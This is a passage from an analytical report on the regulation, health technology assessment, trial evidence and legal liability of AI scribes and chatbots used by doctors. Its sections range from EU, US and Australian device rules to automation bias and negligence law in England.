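The delegates also warned that strong safeguards in regulated tools could backfire, because users may find those tools less helpful and turn to general models with fewer limits. They proposed that unregulated models stop giving medical advice. That would protect some patients, but the *IatroBench* results show that withholding advice can also cause harm. It would also be difficult to define medical advice so that a chatbot could still explain what anaemia is but not recommend a dangerous dose.

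### The European Union

EU device law also starts from the manufacturer's intended purpose, but it classifies software more strictly. Under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Most other software is Class I, but software that monitors the body's processes is classified higher. A scribe that suggests diagnoses would therefore almost certainly need a certificate from an outside body in the EU. In Great Britain, whether it needs one depends on whether its suggestions count as direct diagnosis.

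In practice, York reports, companies sell scribes in the EU as non-devices, as Class I devices and as Class IIa devices. He says specialists have argued for almost a decade about whether any software device can be Class I under EU law. He also mentions a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a claim to improve patient outcomes doesn't by itself make a product a device. On that reading, the second half of the claim in Example 7 would not count towards making the product a device in the EU, although "guides diagnosis" still might. The difference matters within the UK, because Northern Ireland follows EU device rules.

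The EU's AI Act adds duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. An AI-based device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, which generally means Class IIa or above. These duties will apply to devices from August 2028, a year later than the Act originally provided. Makers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, such as keeping technical documentation, but none requires them to test a model's clinical advice.

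Article 25 of the Act comes closer than any of the device rules to taking account of what users do. Any person or organisation that changes the intended purpose of an AI system, including a general-purpose one, in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its "provider" and takes on the duties that normally fall on the maker. A hospital that set up a general chatbot as a diagnostic assistant for its staff could fall under this rule.

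The case for treating a doctor as a provider is much weaker if she only types one question into the same chatbot. She has used the system for diagnosis but hasn't supplied it to anyone for that purpose, and one conversation is unlikely to make a chatbot a Class IIa device. If regulators did treat her as a provider, she would need to write technical documentation for a model she can't inspect. Article 25 is therefore more likely to affect organisations and developers than clinicians acting alone.

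### The United States and Australia

The United States exempts some software that makes clinical recommendations. Congress created the exemption in 2016, and on 6 January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on applying it. To qualify, software must meet four conditions. Its maker must not intend it to process medical images or certain signals, such as those from laboratory test equipment (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). The maker must intend it to display or analyse medical information, to support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations (Haynes Boone, *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*).

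A tool that offers doctors a differential diagnosis can meet these conditions, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. The same tool would probably be a device in Great Britain. The FDA also now intends not to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to make this policy permanent.

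The fourth condition doesn't fit language models well. A doctor can check the sources a tool cites without reviewing the basis for its recommendation, because a model's written explanation doesn't necessarily reflect how it produced that recommendation. The condition also concerns what the maker intends doctors to be able to do, so a product can satisfy it even if most doctors never open a source.

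Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts that critics of the previous guidance, issued in 2022, complained that the FDA had added restrictions to the exemption with arguably no basis in the statute. The dispute matters less for ordinary scribes and general chatbots. In 2025 The Medical Republic reported that the FDA didn't treat scribes as devices, on the grounds that they only summarise information that clinicians can check. A general chatbot whose maker makes no medical claims doesn't need the exemption.

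Australia has moved towards a position similar to the MHRA's. In mid-2025 its regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), still treated most scribes as record-keeping tools. Later that year it decided that some were medical devices, as MedBound Times' *Can You Say No to Your Doctor Using an AI Scribe?* explains. The TGA counts a scribe as a device if its maker intends it to propose diagnoses or treatments that the clinician hasn't mentioned. The article suggests that patients ask their doctor whether a scribe needs TGA registration, but many doctors would struggle to answer.

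Some of the errors that worry Australian critics could come from a scribe that isn't regulated as a medical device because its maker intends it only to take notes. Pursuit's *We need to regulate the 'Wild West' of medical AI scribes*, from the University of Melbourne, gives two examples. One scribe recorded an entire neurological examination that never took place, and another recorded an oral contraceptive for a male patient.

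### Proposals to change the UK rules

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on a new framework. The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, six weeks after the guidance on scribes, drawing on evidence from more than 12,000 people. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission found that many manufacturers declare their own AI products to be Class I, so regulators have a limited understanding of the risks and benefits. It suggested that some of these products may need more scrutiny before use. It also called for a clearer definition of a medical device and a classification system that addresses the known limits of self-declaration.

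The commission's best-known proposal is staged authorisation, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would first use a new AI model under close supervision and tight limits, and the maker would get fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe in practice. Regulators would monitor AI devices continuously, the public could look up safety information about each one, and the MHRA would gain stronger enforcement powers, including fines.

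Staged authorisation suits language models better than a single approval because it produces evidence from real consultations. But the scheme applies only to medical devices, so unless ministers also widen the definition of a medical device, it would not cover a scribe that only summarises or a chatbot on a doctor's phone. The commission can only advise, and the government has promised a separate response.

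The AI Airlock's recommendations overlap with the commission's. One is for guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer and its approved body agree in advance which updates the manufacturer may make and how it will test them. These plans are not yet a formal part of UK law. They could make planned updates safer, but a scribe maker can't easily plan for changes that another company makes to the underlying model. Manufacturers in the programme told the MHRA that such changes are hard to trace to a particular event.

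Another Airlock case suggests that regulators should look at the whole product instead of each new feature. The case involved an AI health coach that Numan, a digital health company, presents as a wellness tool. Workshop participants began to see the coach as a medical device once it combined blood results, long-term memory of the user and condition-specific advice, although each feature seemed low-risk by itself. The same could happen to a scribe if its supplier added access to past records, then reminders, then suggested referrals.

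The MHRA recommends that the wider health system find ways to make someone clearly accountable for products outside device law. One idea from the workshop is a "Disqualification Statement", in which a maker explains why its product isn't a device and how it stops the product from taking on medical functions. The MHRA couldn't enforce such statements, but a hospital could ask for one before buying. The Department of Health and Social Care has funded a third phase of the Airlock at £1.2 million a year until 2029, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026).

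### What device status reveals about behaviour

If a scribe is registered as Class I, its manufacturer has accepted legal responsibility for it as a device and declared that it complies with the regulations. A hospital can't tell from the registration whether anyone outside the company has read any of the scribe's notes. Experts who advised the Airlock pointed out that registration doesn't even involve checking the manufacturer's statement of intended purpose. Tortus's scribe was a self-declared Class I device when 39% of its notes went beyond its intended purpose without safeguards.

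Delegates at the Airlock workshop worried that companies could present Class I status as a mark of quality, and wanted the MHRA to run an education campaign to correct that impression. Busy clinicians could easily be misled, since "registered medical device" sounds as if the product has passed a test.

Class IIa status is stronger evidence, because an approved body has examined the manufacturer's case for the product. But the certificate covers only the stated use and the version that the body assessed. There might be good evidence for the diagnoses a scribe suggests, but much weaker evidence on how often its letters leave out an allergy. The approved body should reassess the product after a significant change, but the MHRA acknowledges that manufacturers and approved bodies find it hard to agree on which changes to AI are significant.

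Lack of device status is an equally poor guide to accuracy. An unregistered scribe may write better notes than a registered one, and a hospital choosing between them would learn more by asking both suppliers how many invented details and omissions they found when they last tested the current version. A doctor using a general chatbot can't get this information from the device register, because the chatbot isn't on it.

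## What health technology assessment measures

Health technology assessment is used to judge whether a technology, such as a scribe, is worth paying for, while a safety case and a device certificate concern whether it is safe enough to use. Assessors compare the technology with what clinicians would otherwise use, then weigh the difference in benefits and harms against the difference in cost. They could detect that a scribe leaves out allergies, because an error that injures a patient is both a harm and a cost. Whether they do depends on which outcomes they choose and what the available studies recorded.

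### How an assessment proceeds

England's main assessment body is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, or NICE. Its HealthTech programme evaluates devices, diagnostics and digital tools for the NHS. NICE first selects topics, using one process for all its guidance, and decides which programme should handle each.

The assessors then write a scope, which sets the question before anyone looks at the results. For a scribe in general practice, the population might be adults who see a GP, and the comparator might be GPs typing their own notes. The outcomes could include the time taken to finish a note, the GP's exhaustion, errors in the record and harm to patients. They also state in the scope whether the assessment covers one named product or a class of products. NICE expects most HealthTech assessments to cover several technologies, and assesses a single technology when there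 is no other.

These scoping choices can determine the assessment's result. In Sweden, doctors usually dictate notes for a medical secretary to type, so an AI scribe might save the secretary time but create more work for the doctor. If the scope includes time but not errors, a scribe that writes quickly but omits allergies will look successful.

Next, reviewers search for studies that match the scope and judge how much each study's design could have distorted its result. Analysts then model the costs and effects for similar patients with and without the technology. They often measure health in quality-adjusted life years, where one year in full health counts as one. For a scribe, most of the modelled benefit would be staff time, and any effect on patients' health would be an assumption unless a study had measured it. Finally, a committee recommends whether the NHS should use the technology,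 and may recommend it only while more evidence is collected.

NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* describes the evidence a digital product should have before the NHS buys it. This includes evidence of performance relevant to the product's purpose, and economic evidence in proportion to the financial risk. The framework is voluntary. As in device law, the emphasis on purpose can leave out evidence the buyer needs. An AI scribe is meant to save time on notes, so its supplier will naturally offer evidence about time saved, and the buyer may have to ask separately about omissions from the notes.

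NICE's *Real patients, real lives* describes a quicker "early use" assessment, formerly called early value assessment, for promising products with limited evidence. A separate type of assessment covers technologies already in routine use. AI scribes could plausibly qualify for either, since the evidence is immature but thousands of clinicians already rely on them.

### What assessment bodies have published

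Neither NICE nor the Scottish Health Technologies Group, which advises the NHS in Scotland, appears to have published an assessment of any ambient scribe. Canada's Drug Agency included AI for notetaking among the five technologies in its *2025 Watch List* (2025), a horizon scan that takes an early look at technologies likely to matter, but it doesn't seem to have followed this with a full assessment. None of the three bodies seems to have assessed general chatbots as doctors use them.

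The Peterson Health Technology Institute, an American organisation that evaluates digital health products, predicted in *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) that scribes would be among the fastest-adopted technologies in the history of health care. Early adopters told the institute that scribes probably reduced burnout, but the financial effect was unclear. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Ambient Scribes Help With Burnout, But Financial Impact Unclear* (2025), the report also found limited evidence of time saved and uneven uptake among doctors. The report drew on interviews and meetings with health system leaders, AI companies and industry experts, who were well placed to describe buyers' experience but couldn't have supplied an error rate that nobody had measured.

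The most rigorous assessment comes from Camtö, a small HTA unit in the Swedish region of Örebro. *A Systematic Review Comparing Ambient Scribes and Conventional Documentation Methods* (Olsson, Czajkowski and colleagues, 2026) looked for randomised trials in real outpatient clinics. It sought data on the total time until the doctor signed the note, including corrections, and on the accuracy of the scribe's notes compared with conventional ones. It found four relevant trials, all American, and none reported either result.

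The reviewers also had little confidence in the results the trials did report, judging the risk of bias to be high in two trials and unacceptably high in the other two. Participants had mostly volunteered or already struggled with paperwork, and none of the papers clearly described how the comparison group wrote its notes. Olsson and colleagues concluded that the trials didn't justify introducing scribes rapidly. Their review has no economic model. It included only randomised trials with real patients, so it left out laboratory counts of errors such as the one by Asgari and colleagues.

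In February, *Ambient voice technology in health care* (Shand and Morris, 2026) introduced the first findings of a rapid evaluation of scribes in the NHS. Another phase is to follow.

### What the trials measured

The largest of the four trials in the Swedish review ran for two months at the University of California, Los Angeles, and ended in January 2025. Paul Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival scribe, Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. According to *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Nabla cut the time spent on each note by 9.5% relative to the control group. The reduction with DAX was 1.7%, which is compatible with no effect. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits.

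The Nabla group became 41 seconds faster per note and the control group 18 seconds faster, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Olsson and colleagues calculate that this saves about two minutes in a day of ten patients. They multiply 41 seconds by the three visits in which the doctor would use the scribe, which looks like a mistake because the 41 seconds is an average over all notes, with or without the scribe. The saving over ten notes is therefore nearly seven minutes, or just under four after subtracting the control group's improvement.

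Even the four-minute saving may be an overestimate, because the trial counted the time physicians spent writing in the record system but not the time they spent correcting drafts in the scribe's own software. A doctor who spent an extra minute there restoring a missing allergy could still appear to have saved time.

Both scribes also appeared to improve burnout scores, by about 7% compared with the control group. The researchers relied on a survey to measure errors. Physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and that the most common were omissions and wrong pronouns. But they could report only the errors they had noticed, so the survey can't show how many remained in signed notes. The trial also recorded one mild safety event.

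The Swedish review doesn't mention a University of Wisconsin trial published in the same December 2025 issue of *NEJM AI* as the UCLA trial. In this stepped-wedge trial, 66 clinicians started using Abridge's scribe in three randomly chosen waves, and those still waiting served as the comparison. The clinicians wrote 71,487 notes over 24 weeks, 38% of them with the scribe, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. The score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. Professional fulfilment rose, but not by a meaningful amount.

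Time spent on notes fell by 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* gives the saving as 30 minutes, but that figure matches the trial's result for work outside normal hours. The after-hours result lost statistical significance once the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of observations.

The Wisconsin trial did assess the notes. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports average scores of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness across 7,966 notes, apparently scored by a language model. These averages suggest that the typical note is good, but a few dangerous notes among thousands would barely change them. The paper gives no comparable scores for notes that clinicians wrote themselves, although professional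 coders found that diagnosis codes fitted the AI-assisted notes better.

In a third randomised trial, *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), 160 clinicians at an American academic medical centre tried two scribes in random order. Users were more satisfied with one scribe, which also saved them about three minutes more a day than the other. Burnout fell with both. The main outcomes were again satisfaction, burnout and time, rather than note errors or harm to patients.

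Some of the most striking results come from studies without random assignment. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six American health systems and found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. But people often improve during a study for other reasons. The control group at UCLA, for example, became 18 seconds faster without a scribe. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a larger observational study that tracked five US hospitals for over two years and linked scribes to 16 fewer minutes of documentation a day.

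*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong et al., 2026) pooled the research and found lower workload and burnout among users of AI scribes, but only in groups of early adopters who had volunteered. The effect on time saved was uncertain, and most of the evidence concerned two products, Abridge and DAX Copilot. A hospital that gives a different scribe to reluctant staff may not get the same results.

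Researchers in the US Veterans Health Administration assessed note quality more directly by playing recordings of standardised patient visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians and comparing their notes, according to Respiratory Therapy. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the scribes' notes were consistently worse, especially in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the scribes, because in a clinic a doctor would correct the draft before signing it. The researchers recommend using scribes only for drafts.

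Other effects on care are harder to measure in a trial. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences* describes clinicians who didn't recognise their own notes, or didn't remember the patient at the next visit. A doctor might save five minutes on a note but need them again at the follow-up appointment, and measuring the time spent per note would not show this.

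### How few serious errors would cancel the gain

Suppose that a scribe saves £4 of clinician time per consultation, and that each serious error costs £10,000 on average in further treatment, investigation and compensation. Here, a serious error means one that harms a patient. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how an economic model would balance time against harm:

Break-even rate = saving per consultation ÷ cost per serious error = £4 ÷ £10,000 = 0.0004

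Over 10,000 consultations, the scribe saves £40,000, which is also what four serious errors cost. If it leads to four more serious errors over those consultations than doctors would have made without it, the saving is lost.

The break-even error rate is sensitive to both the value of the time saved and the cost of a serious error. A £4 saving is equivalent to two minutes of a doctor's time at £120 an hour. In the UCLA trial, Nabla's advantage over the control group averaged 23 seconds across all notes. If the whole advantage came from the 29.5% of visits in which physicians used the scribe, it was about 78 seconds per scribed visit. That time is worth £2.60, before subtracting the licence fee or the time spent editing drafts. At £2.60, the break-even rate falls to 2.6 in 10,000. If serious errors cost £50,000 on average, a £4 saving would offset less than one extra error in 10,000 notes.

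An economic model could also count benefits such as less exhausted doctors, who may also make fewer mistakes, or savings from replacing human scribes. Afshar and Baumann report that the number of Wisconsin clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35 after the rollout, which cut costs by $4.4 million. In a purely financial calculation, savings that large would raise the break-even error rate. But the hospital would keep the savings while patients suffered the harm, and a break-even rate doesn't show whether that is fair.

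Major errors in drafts are far more common than four in 10,000, but most never harm anyone, because the doctor corrects the draft or nobody acts on the mistake. Nobody seems to know what fraction causes harm. The economic case for a scribe could depend on that fraction, and the published trials were much too small to estimate it.

The DAX group at UCLA, which had 24,696 visits, shows why. Suppose that notes written in the usual way lead to serious errors in 10 of every 10,000 visits. The researchers would then expect about 25 serious errors in the group even without a scribe. The physicians used DAX in roughly 8,300 of those visits, so if it caused four extra errors per 10,000 visits, the total would rise by about three, to 28. Chance alone would often move a count of 25 up or down by five, so the researchers could not distinguish an increase of three from chance.

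A trial would need about 117,000 notes in each group, by the standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 14 serious errors per 10,000. That assumes doctors in the scribe group use the scribe for every visit. A real trial would need more notes, because notes by the same doctor tend to share faults. The whole UCLA trial covered about 72,000 visits. The Wisconsin trial needed only 66 clinicians because it was designed to detect a moderate change in well-being.

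Besides running a large trial, researchers would have to find the errors by checking notes against recordings and following up the patients. A trial could instead count something more frequent, such as allergies missing from signed notes, and would then need far fewer visits. The economic model would still need an assumption about how often a missing allergy leads to harm, but it would start from a measured rate.

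### Tools that never reach an assessor

Companies are unlikely to submit a free chatbot for assessment. Suppliers usually take part because a favourable recommendation helps them sell to the NHS, but doctors can open a chatbot in a browser without the NHS buying it. Submission could also create a problem, because the company would have to describe a clinical use to define the population and outcomes, and that description could help qualify the chatbot as a medical device.

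NICE could in theory choose to assess a general-purpose AI tool itself. It would still have to decide which version of the tool to assess, with which instructions, and for which of the many things doctors ask it. Evidence would also be scarce, because nobody outside the company that runs the tool can see how doctors use their personal accounts. Free answer tools restricted to clinicians present a similar problem, because there is often no purchasing decision for a NICE recommendation to inform.

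### Reports on products that have since changed

The UCLA trial ended in January 2025, the paper appeared that November, and the Swedish review followed in April 2026, so the reviewers were assessing software that was at least 15 months old. Another of their four trials ran in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT was released. An assessment of a hip implant can still be valid after such delays because the implant stays the same, but an AI scribe may have a new model and new instructions by the time the report comes out.

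Updates to an AI system can make it unclear what the assessors examined and whether their evidence still applies. A University of Sheffield report on assessing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, calls this "evidence decay". The report also criticises vague product descriptions, which leave out settings and uses that affect safety and cost.

Products can change during a trial too. Afshar and Baumann warn that an AI scribe may not work the same way in week 15 as in week 2. A trial's single average could therefore mix results from several versions.

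### Control groups that already use AI

A trial needs a control group that works without the tool, but doctors in that group may use a scribe or chatbot on their own phones. Suppose an approved scribe saves 60 seconds a note, and doctors in the control group secretly use an equally good one for 15% of their notes. The control group then averages nine seconds less per note, so the trial measures a saving of only 51 seconds. Similarly, if both scribes cause extra errors, the unapproved one adds errors to the control group and makes the approved one look safer than it is.

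Olsson and colleagues found a version of this problem in the 2022 trial, where some doctors due to start using the scribe later began early. None of the four trials clearly defined usual care, so readers can't tell how many control doctors used other AI tools. Researchers could ask these doctors in confidence, though some probably wouldn't admit it.

Keeping AI out of the control group wouldn't entirely solve the problem. In a hospital where many doctors already use their own chatbots, the manager deciding whether to buy a scribe needs to know how it compares with the current mix of chatbots and typing, not with typing alone. An approved scribe might save no time compared with the tools on doctors' phones and still be worth buying if it leaks less patient data or leaves fewer allergies out of the notes. The published trials don't measure either benefit.

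### Assessing a class, or reassessing continuously

Assessors could address many of these problems by evaluating a class of tools at once, as researchers did in the veterans' study when they tested 11 scribes on the same recordings. Such a test is quick to repeat, and clinicians in the control group can't secretly use a chatbot if they write their notes under supervision.

An assessment body would need to publish results for each product and version rather than one verdict for the whole class. The two scribes at UCLA had different effects on time, as did the two that Chowdhury and colleagues compared, and error rates can vary even more. If the body published a favourable report on "ambient scribes" in general, doctors would have reason to assume that it covered whichever one they had downloaded.

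Continuous reassessment handles updates better. The Sheffield report argues that reviews at fixed intervals suit frontier AI poorly, because the risk depends on what has changed rather than how much time has passed. The Wisconsin team checks its scribe on a rolling two-week basis for sudden shifts in how clinicians use it and how long their notes take. Any such shift prompts an investigation. The researchers saw no drift during the trial and have published their methods for other health systems in *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025).

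Monitoring of this kind improves on a report that nobody updates, but the choice of measure matters as much as it did in the trials. If an update caused the scribe to drop allergies, notes might take no longer than before, so timing them might not reveal the omission. Repeating the same test consultations would be more likely to reveal it. Assessors could test ChatGPT this way without OpenAI's cooperation, but they would be testing their own instructions, and a doctor who types hers in a hurry between patients may get a different note.

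## Whether clinicians catch the errors, and who answers for them

Hospital safety cases, the MHRA's exemption for ordinary AI scribes and the economic case for buying them all depend on the assumption that doctors will correct most of the errors in a draft. NHS England makes users "responsible and accountable" for the accuracy of what goes into the record. It tells staff to check the notes every time, soon enough for the review to be meaningful.

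### What a review has to achieve

A doctor who reviews a draft carefully can still let many errors through, because correcting an error takes four steps. She has to notice that something is wrong or missing, have something to check it against (such as her memory, the transcript or the patient's record), have enough time to check, and change the text before she signs it, because colleagues may act on it afterwards. The rates here are hypothetical, but if she completed each step nine times in ten, she would correct 0.9^4, or about 66%, of the errors. If she noticed only half of the omissions and still completed each of the other steps nine times in ten, she would correct about 36% of them.

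Omissions are harder to notice than inventions because the doctor has to recall the consultation unprompted rather than recognise a false statement in front of her. Recall is harder still if she leaves twenty drafts until the end of the clinic. A scribe may also weaken her memory of the conversation, since she no longer has to pick out the important points as the patient speaks.

The transcript can help if the speech recognition caught the remark, but listening to the whole recording takes as long as the consultation did. NHS England also lets organisations delete both the recording and the transcript once a clinician has signed off the summary, unless they need to keep them to monitor the tool.

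Checking the scribe's output also takes up some of the time it was meant to save. *AI in the NHS must support doctors*, from MDDUS, which defends doctors in legal disputes, describes a concern that digital systems will add work and leave clinicians responsible for correcting the output.

A doctor who asks a chatbot for advice has no draft to sign, so she has to catch any mistake before she acts on the advice. She may also not know enough to catch it, since that is often why she asked.

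### How doctors respond to wrong advice

Researchers studied automation bias in aviation long before doctors had chatbots. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed the bias to limited attention. According to that summary, people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they are under mental strain, as doctors in a busy clinic often are.

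The most direct test with a language model is a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, which Qazi and colleagues describe in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Three assessors marked the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in.

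Physicians who received only unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This difference is averaged over all six cases, only three of which contained planted errors. If the errors affected only those three cases, the loss on them was about 28 points. The physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and were free to ignore the advice.

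The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether physicians given partly flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. The advice also contained errors in half the cases, a much higher rate than a good model would produce. But doctors who see fewer errors may become less watchful.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) looked at what persuades doctors to change their minds. They asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each, then showed them an AI answer with its sources and let them revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

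In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one source did.

The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the supportive citations at random. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it. Even so, the result casts doubt on the idea that citations let doctors check a tool's advice. Looking at the sources helped the physicians accept good answers, but it also seems to have reassured them about some bad ones. Chanda and colleagues argue that the physicians were not deferring blindly, since they rejected wrong advice about two-thirds of the time. But they did not reject it the other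 third of the time, which matters to a hospital that relies on their review to stop dangerous errors.

Experiments on medical images show that the effect can be much larger. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

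The effect was smaller among pathology experts who judged whether tissue samples were above or below a 25% threshold. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), while correct advice led them to fix a mistake in 29. The 7% understates how often wrong advice misled the experts, because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right. Time pressure did not change the rate but seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

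None of these experiments involved an AI scribe. They tested whether doctors reject a wrong suggestion that they can see on the screen, so the results may overstate how often doctors would notice an allergy missing from a scribe's note.

### When AI improves decisions

Doctors can also go wrong by ignoring good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave a random half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

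Later trials have been more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026), which proposes a test for AI second opinions, summarises two of them. In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians using GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave its opinion before or after the physician. Physicians using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

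These results are compatible with those of Qazi and colleagues. Doctors who rely on a model that is usually right do better on average, but they also make some mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by almost five to one, which is a good reason to give doctors such tools.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, which tested spoken advice during mock consultations, makes the same point about most earlier trials. Evidence from real clinics is harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of specialists who had a chatbot's help with those of specialists who didn't, and a classifier could barely tell them apart. The researchers took this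 as evidence that the specialists weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show how many errors the specialists would have caught.

### Why editing is a poor measure of checking

Software can easily record how much of a scribe's draft a doctor changes, but the figure is ambiguous. A doctor may leave a draft alone because it is accurate or because she hasn't read it. Heavy editing may mean that she is correcting facts, or only that she dislikes the scribe's style.

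A more useful measure would compare errors before and after review. If 1,000 drafts contained 100 major errors and the signed notes still contained 40, the doctors caught 60%. The scribe trials described earlier measured time, burnout and in one case the quality of notes, but they don't seem to have counted errors both before and after review. A hospital could get a rough figure by putting inventions into drafts of mock consultations, deleting details from them, and counting how many of these errors its staff correct. It should report inventions and omissions separately, since a good score on inventions could hide a poor one on omissions. Staff who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual, so the result would be an upper estimate.

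### Training and design

Physicians in the Pakistani trial were still susceptible to wrong advice after 20 hours of training. Every participant had the training, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The paper on spoken advice cites other work suggesting that AI helps doctors more when they are trained or when the software is part of a collaborative process. Training may therefore help doctors use good advice more than it helps them spot bad advice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's limits and then worked through an exercise with a chatbot.

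Explanations may not help clinicians catch AI errors. According to *AI Consilium*, Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate even when the software showed a visual explanation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations and that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify.

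That last finding suggests making verification easier. A scribe could list every allergy, medicine and symptom in the transcript beside the draft and highlight those the draft leaves out, so the doctor would not have to find omissions from memory. The list would rely on the same transcript and perhaps the same model, so it could miss the same things as the draft. A vendor would also need to test whether doctors read it.

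### The duty to the patient in England

When a patient suffers harm, the first legal question is whether someone was negligent. English courts use the Bolam test, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion would support what she did. A later case, Bolitho, added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis. The patient must also prove that the negligence probably caused the harm.

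NHS Resolution handles negligence claims against the NHS in England. Its *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* applies these rules to AI but notes that no relevant case has yet clarified them. Lawyers might ask whether the doctor used her own judgement, followed her training and took account of the tool's known limits. A doctor who signed a letter without reading it would struggle to answer these questions. One who read it carefully but didn't notice that an allergy had been left out might have a defence, if experts agreed that responsible colleagues miss such things too.

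The hospital has its own non-delegable duty, which it can't pass on by giving the work to somebody else. NHS England says a trust or GP practice keeps this duty because it controls the patient's treatment, although it may still take legal action against the supplier. Pulse's *GP liability warning as health secretary pushes use of AI in NHS* quotes much the same wording from the April 2025 version of the guidance, so this advice has stayed the same while the rules on device status changed.

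NHS England's wording makes the duty sound like a fallback for when nobody else is clearly liable. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes legal statements on new technology, takes a firmer view. *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Clyde & Co, explains that a trust using AI diagnostic tools still holds the duty and is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the tool was defective. The trust is also liable for its employees' negligence at work, which is known as vicarious liability.

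Patients could still go uncompensated. Clyde & Co describes a case in which a clinician reasonably relied on AI, the output was wrong and the patient was harmed. The defendant would argue that nobody was negligent. The patient might then turn to the developer, but the Consumer Protection Act 1987 was written for physical goods, and a chatbot probably isn't a "product" under it, though an X-ray machine with built-in AI might be.

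Doctors may also face criticism for not using AI. The Taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who declines to use a system that is good at finding tumours. Doctors are unlikely to be criticised for not using a general chatbot today, but this would become more likely if trials continued to show that AI improves diagnosis.

### What happens when the tool was unapproved

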